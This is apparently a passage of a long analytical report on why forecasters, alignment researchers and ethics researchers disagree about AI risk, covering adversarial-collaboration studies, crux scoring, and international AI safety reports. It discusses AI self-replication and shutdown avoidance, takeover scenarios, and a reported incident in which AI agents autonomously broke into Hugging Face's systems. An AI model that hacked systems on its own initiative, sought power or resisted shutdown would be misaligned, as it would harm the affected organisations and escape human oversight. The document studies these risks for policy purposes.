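The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because forecasting closed a month before the release of ChatGPT. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI models reached a gold-medal score in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Their records therefore give little reason to trust one group's forecasts for 2100 over the other's.

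Some readers thought the tournament was a poor test of persuasion. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI causing human extinction before, and one participant wrote that discussion within teams had declined over time. The institute designed its next project to address these complaints.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the adversarial collaboration, which ran in April and May 2023. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

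The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The team expected them to put the chance above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

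The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which here meant events observable by 2030 that would change their estimates. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and questioned specialists from organisations including DeepMind.

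| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

By the end of the debate, the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group almost agreed. The sceptics' estimates differed by a factor of 20,000, far more than the two groups' medians did.

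The debate caused little of the change in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them cited how governments and the public had responded to AI risk that spring. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because so many leading figures had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the rest did not change. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched the arguments the other side gave for its own view. The sceptics had also done most of the extra reading, so if they had lacked only good arguments for concern, their median should have risen by more than 0.02 points.

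### How to score a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues gave each possible crux two scores. The *value of information* measures how much one person can expect to learn from the answer:

value of information = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far each answer would move the person's forecast. A question scores highly if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecast a lot. The team compared each score with the maximum, the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

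The *value of discrimination* measures how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. For forecasts p and q, the study's measure of disagreement works out as:

disagreement = (p − q) × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q)

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The logarithm of the odds gives more weight to the difference between 0.1% and 1% than percentage points do.

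The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. A sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael answered as follows:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
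| Existential catastrophe, forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| The same, if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| The same, if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The answer is worth 1.35% of the oracle's to Yael, but only about 0.01% to Blake, whose forecast hardly depends on it.

The team combined the two estimates of the probability of METR's finding by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. The study gives 21.48 points, apparently because it applied the 5.35% reduction calculated on the logarithmic measure to the original 22.7 points. By either figure, answering the best question the participants could find would remove, on average, only about a twentieth of the disagreement.

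Even that small improvement depends on whose forecast of METR's finding one uses. The expected gap shrinks to 20.9 points with Blake's 15% but stays at 22.7 with Yael's 31.5%, since nobody can consistently expect their own estimate to fall. The two would move closer mainly because Yael would become less worried if the abilities failed to appear, not because Blake would become more worried.

The low scores partly follow from arithmetic. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. If sceptics thought the answer to a question would very likely persuade them, their estimates would already be higher.

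### What would change each side's mind

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Everyone then made ten-minute forecasts on the 33 most promising, and spent about an hour on each of four questions. These are some of the median answers, to compare with starting estimates of 25% and 0.10%:

| Event by 2030 | Its chance: concerned / sceptics | Existential catastrophe if it happens: concerned / sceptics |
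|---|---|---|
| METR finds the abilities described above | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of existential catastrophe | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% |
| Experts broadly accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
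| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% / 0.3% | 20% / 1% |

Each group would learn most by 2030 from whether people like themselves had changed their minds. The sceptics' median estimate would not change if alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that people whose reasoning they trust would have changed their minds because of new evidence, and that this evidence would persuade them too. They doubt that participants were simply deferring to their peers.

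Several subjects that dominate public debate had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group. These included US economic growth of 4% a year and a law requiring companies to test AI before release. Much faster growth, with world output at least 15% above its previous peak by 2070, mattered a great deal to the concerned group. Ten of the 22 participants would become more worried if this happened, because it would show how powerful AI was, while eight would become less worried, because it would suggest that people could control AI.

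With 11 people on each side, much of the ranking is noise. It is also unclear whether people can predict their own reactions. After ten minutes on a scenario in which AI causes two disasters, the second worse than the first, the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe in that case was 37%. After an hour on it, the median was 17%. Many of them also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet policy was the main reason they gave for changing those estimates during the project.

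### The cruxes in late 2026

The answer to one of the 33 questions is now yes. It asked whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list from 1900, or one of the Millennium problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found a proof for the Navier-Stokes problem in 88 hours. The agents relied heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, but completed a step that the two had been unable to complete. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's and the Millennium list, followed in November.

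The people who were sceptical about extinction had thought AI was more likely to solve such a problem than the concerned group did, at 20% against 10%. Their median forecast earns a better Brier score, 0.64 against 0.81, so people could doubt that AI will kill everyone without having a low opinion of its abilities. But the result should hardly affect the dispute, because neither group's median estimate of existential catastrophe depended much on it. The sceptics' median was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not, while the concerned group's was 20% if AI succeeded and 23.75% if it failed.

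The breach of Hugging Face is more relevant to what the two sides disagreed about. It does not settle the METR question by itself, because an evaluator would have to conclude that models have all three abilities. It also bears on one of the sceptics' five most informative questions, whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%. Autonomous hacking counts as seeking power, but the question's wording leaves it unclear whether stopping a test run would count as disabling the system.

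### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about whether AI would eventually do great harm than about whether it would do so this century. At a participant's suggestion, the team asked about a wider set of outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. These are the median chances that AI causes at least one of them:

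| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. Over the whole period, the concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

Under the wider definition of harm, the two groups' forecasts for the period before 2100 are closer as a ratio but further apart in percentage points. The concerned group's median is less than five times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times in the forecasts of existential catastrophe at the end of the project, but the gap is 27 percentage points instead of 20. The groups are close by both measures only over the longer period.

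The debate supports a specific version of the time-horizon explanation, in which the two groups expected trouble at different times. Both were asked about the same century and still disagreed, so the cause wasn't that one side cared only about the near future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Yet the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected robots to lag behind software and some important tasks to keep needing people. They also gave a 20% chance that society would develop such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

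Forecasts for the year 3023 deserve little weight as predictions, since no one has shown any skill at that range. They are more useful as a sign that the sceptics do not consider AI safe. The sceptics' median forecast was higher than the concerned group's for one harm, a large fall in well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI (4% against 2%). One sceptic thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

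The focus on extinction also confused some people who were worried about AI. One reader commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary that the headline question could be misleading, because they thought extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the remaining disagreement went beyond AI. Each side thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humans are hard to wipe out, while the concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

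The two groups also disagreed about whether extinction or survival needs a long chain of events. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of extinction is then about 3%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, with the same chances, the probability of extinction is about 97%. The disagreement is therefore about which outcome happens by default. The sceptics thought AI would have to develop an unusual goal before it harmed everyone. The concerned group thought many ordinary goals would lead a very capable AI to take resources that people need.

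The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see the danger in a real system. This is the best support so far for the explanation that experts disagree because their standards of evidence differ. The study can't show where those standards come from, but Rosenberg and colleagues list training, personality and social incentives as possible causes.

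### Specialists against generalists

The debate was not a clean test of whether disciplines disagree. The team chose people because their estimates were far apart, so the size of the gap does not measure how far apart two fields are. It was also mostly a debate between specialists worried about AI and generalists who were not. The specialists may know more about AI, or they may have chosen the field because they were already afraid. The sceptics' doubts could come from forecasting experience, from less technical knowledge, or from having been selected for low estimates.

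A better test would put specialists on both sides, such as alignment researchers and machine-learning researchers who doubt their arguments. LEAP compares professional groups and does not select people because they disagree, but its members do not work in pairs to find out what would change their minds.

No comparable exercise seems to have brought alignment researchers together with AI ethics researchers or economists. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, comes closest in aim. It examines arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast and sorts them into disagreements about definitions, facts, causes and morals. This method can identify where a disagreement lies, but it does not require the speakers to say what evidence would change their minds.

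A debate between ethics and alignment researchers would probably need to focus on priorities rather than forecasts. The two sides could say how they would divide $100 million between fairness and alignment research, then look for findings that would change the division. For example, data on funders' past spending could test the argument that alignment research distracts from fairness research.

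## Joint reports and proposals for a shared agenda

Experts from different fields write reports together more often than they debate in pairs. A joint report can describe many risks without ranking them. The International AI Safety Report, the best-known example, covered both bias and loss of control in its first edition but dropped bias from its second. Proposals for a shared agenda go further and call for the communities to support the same measures, even if for different reasons.

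### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026.

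The second edition lists 33 writers besides Bengio, from several sides of the disputes over AI risk. Carina Prunkl, a lead writer, had earlier criticized the labels "near-term" and "long-term" in work with Jess Whittlestone. Shalaleh Rismani co-wrote the 2023 taxonomy of sociotechnical harms. Kapoor, Casper and Kasirzadeh were also writers. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction, as well as Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Daron Acemoglu. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed a draft, but none of the writers is listed as working for an AI developer.

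Governments have a more limited role. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* describes an advisory panel of nominees from the UN, the EU, the OECD and the 30 nations invited to the Bletchley summit. The panel comments on a draft, but the writers decide what to change.

Nearly all the writers work in North America or Europe, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing seems to be the only exception. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia have seats on the advisory panel, but advisers have less influence than the people who write the first draft. Several writers came from organisations concerned with severe risks, such as Apollo Research, SaferAI and GovAI, but none came from AI Now or DAIR, which study the harms of existing systems. The civil society reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch group that checks software for bias.

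### Why bias disappeared, and why there is no ranking

The 2025 edition discussed bias and loss of control in neighbouring sections of a chapter on malfunctions, treating both as cases of AI doing something its developers did not intend. That description fits a hiring program that unexpectedly favours men better than it fits the Dutch benefits model, which used nationality because officials had included it.

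The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable AI. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. They chose to concentrate on the subjects with the most scientific uncertainty and to leave broader concerns to others, including a new UN panel. Eight risks remain:

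- criminal use of AI-generated content
- manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- unreliable systems
- loss of control
- effects on jobs
- weaker human autonomy

This division of labour is sensible, but choosing the scope also sets priorities. A minister who reads only the 2026 edition will learn about loss of control but not about discrimination. The edition gives each of the eight risks between five and eight pages, which suggests little preference among them.

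Under its rules, the report should explain where experts disagree and why. Bengio and colleagues write that some economists expect new jobs to replace those that AI automates, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. They also present four OECD scenarios for AI progress by 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The 2025 edition reported that some experts found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

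Readers learn what the positions are, but not how many experts hold each one or which fields those experts work in. The text also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio. Surveys, by contrast, count opinions but often give few of the reasons for them.

To rank the risks, the writers would have had to agree on how to compare deaths, lost wages and weaker critical thinking. They would also have had to compare very different kinds of evidence. Criminals already use AI for scams, while the case for a severe loss of control rests largely on laboratory studies and theory. Scams would rank near the top by strength of evidence but near the bottom by worst possible outcome.

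Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They thus acknowledge the concerns of both researchers who want documented harm and those who fear that proof will come too late, but the dilemma doesn't establish how much evidence a government needs before acting.

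### The UN's panel and its critics

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (Euronews, 2026). They come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa, so the panel is much more international than the International AI Safety Report's writing group. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate (UN Scientific Panel on AI, *Panel Members*). Another member, Joelle Barral, works for Google DeepMind (Dawn, *UN unveils independent panel on AI*, 2026).

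The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) lists bias and loss of control together as alignment risks, along with deception and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. It also covers subjects that the 2026 International AI Safety Report leaves out or treats only briefly, such as sexual deepfakes and languages that AI handles badly. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

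The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report share people and evidence, so agreement between them only weakly confirms the findings of either. Bengio leads or co-leads both, two other UN panel members are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel cites that report for several of its own claims.

The UN panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement. Its preliminary report does this well for economics, setting out forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with sharply falling wages. Elsewhere the report mostly presents a "broad consensus", with a note that members need not endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that this obscures differences that governments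 need to see. They also ask why catastrophic risk is so prominent while the harms of existing systems are covered in less depth, and note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members.

The table of contents only partly supports this complaint. Of the seven chapters that present findings by subject, one covers human rights and democracy, another covers culture and child safety, and loss of control shares a chapter with cyberattacks and the environment. The panel's later choice of topics fits the complaint better. It had named the environment and child safety among the subjects for its shorter briefs, but published its first, in September, on the breach of Hugging Face. That was a reasonable response to a major event, but it put loss of control ahead of the other subjects.

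Tucker and colleagues also ask who funds the panel. It names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts and publishes no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

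Before that, in May 2024, the advisory body surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries for its report *Governing AI for Humanity*. It asked how concerned they were that various harms from AI would become much more serious or widespread within 18 months. About 78% were concerned or very concerned about damage to the reliability of information, 75% about states using AI in armed conflict, 74% about inequality, including the concentration of wealth and power, and 67% about discrimination. The UN found many of the respondents through its own networks.

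Even so, the panel's list of risks leaves out one of the experts' most common concerns. Three-quarters of those surveyed worried about AI in war, but the General Assembly had limited the panel to non-military uses.

### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that researchers concerned with near-term risks and those concerned with long-term risks cooperate on selected policies, even if they support them for different reasons. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In one of Sunstein's examples, people agree to protect an endangered species, some because they value nature for its own sake and others because they hope the species will yield a medicine. Stix later helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Maas was one of its informal reviewers.

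In March 2026, for example, left-wing, right-wing and religious groups in the United States jointly called for labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). A fairness researcher and an alignment researcher could both support executive liability without accepting each other's forecasts, the first because it helps victims of discrimination and the second because it makes companies more careful with dangerous models.

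Each side concedes fairly little in this kind of agreement. Researchers who fear extinction accept that a useful law need not mention it, and their critics accept help from people whose fears they consider exaggerated. But the agreement may not last once someone has to write the details. For example, if the liability law applies only above a certain number of deaths, it won't help people who are refused a loan.

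In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Kasirzadeh asks both sides to rethink how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, as well as to change their policies. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

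An invented example shows how smaller harms could matter so much. Suppose a country suffers a severe blackout every ten years and has a 99% chance of restoring order each time. Its chance of collapse over 50 years is about 5%. If years of disinformation and failing institutions, none of them catastrophic on their own, lower the chance of recovery to 80%, the risk of collapse rises to 67%.

If Kasirzadeh is right, alignment researchers who study only a sudden takeover are neglecting part of existential risk, and ethics researchers cannot dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The argument is weakest at its last step, which needs further evidence that the damage would be permanent or global, since societies have recovered from wars, famines and collapsed governments. The idea could also make priorities harder to set, since almost any harm might be a step towards collapse. Some ethics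 researchers may also object that discrimination deserves attention even if it never contributes to a catastrophe.

### Two opposing forecasts and 11 points of agreement

The most detailed list of concessions comes from two groups with very different expectations of AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI that automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, because people and institutions take time to adopt it. Their newsletter of the same name has explained why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

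At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to a joint statement by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine Asterisk published that November. Much of the statement depends on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

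| | Authors of *AI 2027* | Authors of *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| What they concede | Until strong AGI exists, AI is a normal technology that spreads fairly gradually | If strong AGI arrives and people deploy it within a decade, the world will not be normal and their framework will have failed |
| | High test scores overstate how useful AI is in practice | AI may soon match or beat human experts on most existing tests |
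| | Developers should not rely on alignment alone | Alignment is unsolved and worth investing in |
| What they still believe | Other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman, so alignment is essential | Other controls can manage much of the risk |
| | Automating AI research could cause an explosion in capabilities | A lack of real-world data and slow adoption will limit progress |

Both groups want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and governments to hire people who understand AI. They also agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. These policies make sense under either forecast, because people who disagree about how fast AI is progressing can still all want to find out.

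The two groups' agreement did not guarantee that they were right. Both also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029. The Navier-Stokes proof cast doubt on this forecast within a year, even though OpenAI's agents had relied on a human strategy.

The statement is also not an agreement between AI ethics and AI safety. None of its 11 points concerns discrimination, privacy or working conditions. The groups agree that current AI must not have autonomous control over critical systems, but their examples are data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. It is unclear whether government decision-making would include software that selects which parents to investigate for fraud.

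*Expert Survey* (2025) started from research instead of forecasts, asking 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical research on AI safety and security. Few other surveys of AI risk have asked about tractability, although it largely determines what more funding can achieve. The experts gave particularly high ratings to early warning and monitoring, including tests of whether models can deceive people or help with cyberattacks and weapons, and to better oversight of AI agents.

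Sceptics and believers can both support early warning, because a good test can show that a danger is absent as well as present. But the survey covered only safety and security, so it could help a funder choose between two alignment projects but not between alignment and fairness. It also had about half as many experts as research areas, so small differences in the ranking deserve little weight.

### Shared concerns that mean different things

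Three concerns come up in nearly every community: cyberattacks, concentration of power and false information. All three were also among the top concerns of the 272 experts in the Delphi study. Yet people who use the same label may have different harms in mind:

| Label | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals use AI to steal money | AI agents break into systems without anyone telling them to |
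| Concentration of power | A few companies charge high prices and shut out competitors | A government or company uses AI to escape democratic control |
| False information | A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose | Someone fakes a candidate's voice before an election |

The remedies differ too. Making chatbots more accurate would help the patient but would not stop someone from lying. Prosecuting criminals would do little about the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

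The term "loss of control" has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean that AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN Scientific Panel on AI's announcement of the September brief, defines it more broadly as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face breach doesn't meet the first definition, because people did stop it, but it arguably meets the second. Experts who agree on what happened in the breach could therefore still disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

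Reducing one shared risk can make another worse. The UN panel compares models that companies keep private with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies can monitor and block misuse of their private models, though not yet well enough. Outsiders have no control over those models. Open-weight models give outsiders some control but leave the developer almost no way to prevent misuse. Someone who ranks cyberattacks first therefore has a reason to restrict open-weight models, while someone who ranks concentration of power first has a reason to protect them.

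### Incident reports, audits and transparency

The communities agree more easily on how to detect harm. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, points to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where practitioners learned to manage risk through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. A single reporting system could give security specialists reports of new attacks, alignment researchers reports of agents that ignore instructions, and fairness researchers reports of people wrongly refused a benefit.

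That depends on what counts as an incident. The EU AI Act's definition covers deaths and serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it serves several communities. But someone also has to notice the problem and report it. The Dutch tax authority used its model for more than six years, and officials who believed the model was working as intended would have had little reason to report it.

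Audits need similar care. An auditor checking for discrimination needs to know how a system treats different groups of people, while one checking whether a model hides its abilities may need access to its internal workings, which companies seldom give to outsiders. A law that requires "independent audits" without specifying the kind could appear to meet both communities' demands but provide only one kind of audit.

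### The case against a shared agenda

The main objection to a common list is that it can hide conflicts over money. Suppose a government gives a new audit office $20 million a year. If testing an advanced model costs $2 million and checking a welfare system costs $200,000, the office can test ten models, check 100 welfare systems, or do a mix of the two. Every community may have campaigned for the office, but they will disagree about how to spend its first budget.

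Vague wording can also hide disagreements about values. The economists' July 2026 statement, *We Must Act Now*, calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI to complement people. Supporters of retraining and supporters of strict limits on automation can both sign that. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes starting from two broad needs, for people to keep meaningful control over their lives and for rival powers to remain stable enough to make that possible. Few people would object to either, but an economist and a security specialist might want very different laws to achieve them.

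The UN panel and many of its critics agree that too few companies and countries control AI, but the remedy is disputed. The panel suggests that a global fund may help other countries build their own capacity. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* replies that a country could build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. On that view, the fund would send more money to the companies whose control caused the concern.

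A shared agenda also tends to favour proposals that nobody strongly opposes. For example, one group might most want a ban on using AI to assess benefit claims, while another most wants a limit on the size of new models. If each opposes the other's first choice but both accept a rule that companies publish safety reports, that rule becomes the shared agenda, although it was neither group's priority and may change little.

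This matters in practice because there is little evidence that the popular measures work. The UN panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, and concluded that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Companies may also prefer disclosure to stricter rules, since they can publish a report without changing a product.

Supporters of cooperation can reply that a modest measure is better than none, and that joining a campaign for incident reporting does not stop anyone from also campaigning for a ban. That is true if there is enough time and political attention for both campaigns. The case for cooperation is strongest for measures such as a common incident database, which one group can use without leaving less for the others, and weaker for research budgets, where the groups have to compete.

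Joint authors can also make the conflicts easier to see. Kapoor and colleagues accompany many of their points of agreement with a statement of what each side still believes, so readers can tell where cooperation is likely to end. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Scientific Panel on AI to do something similar by publishing competing views and explaining how it chooses its priorities and handles minority positions. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*.
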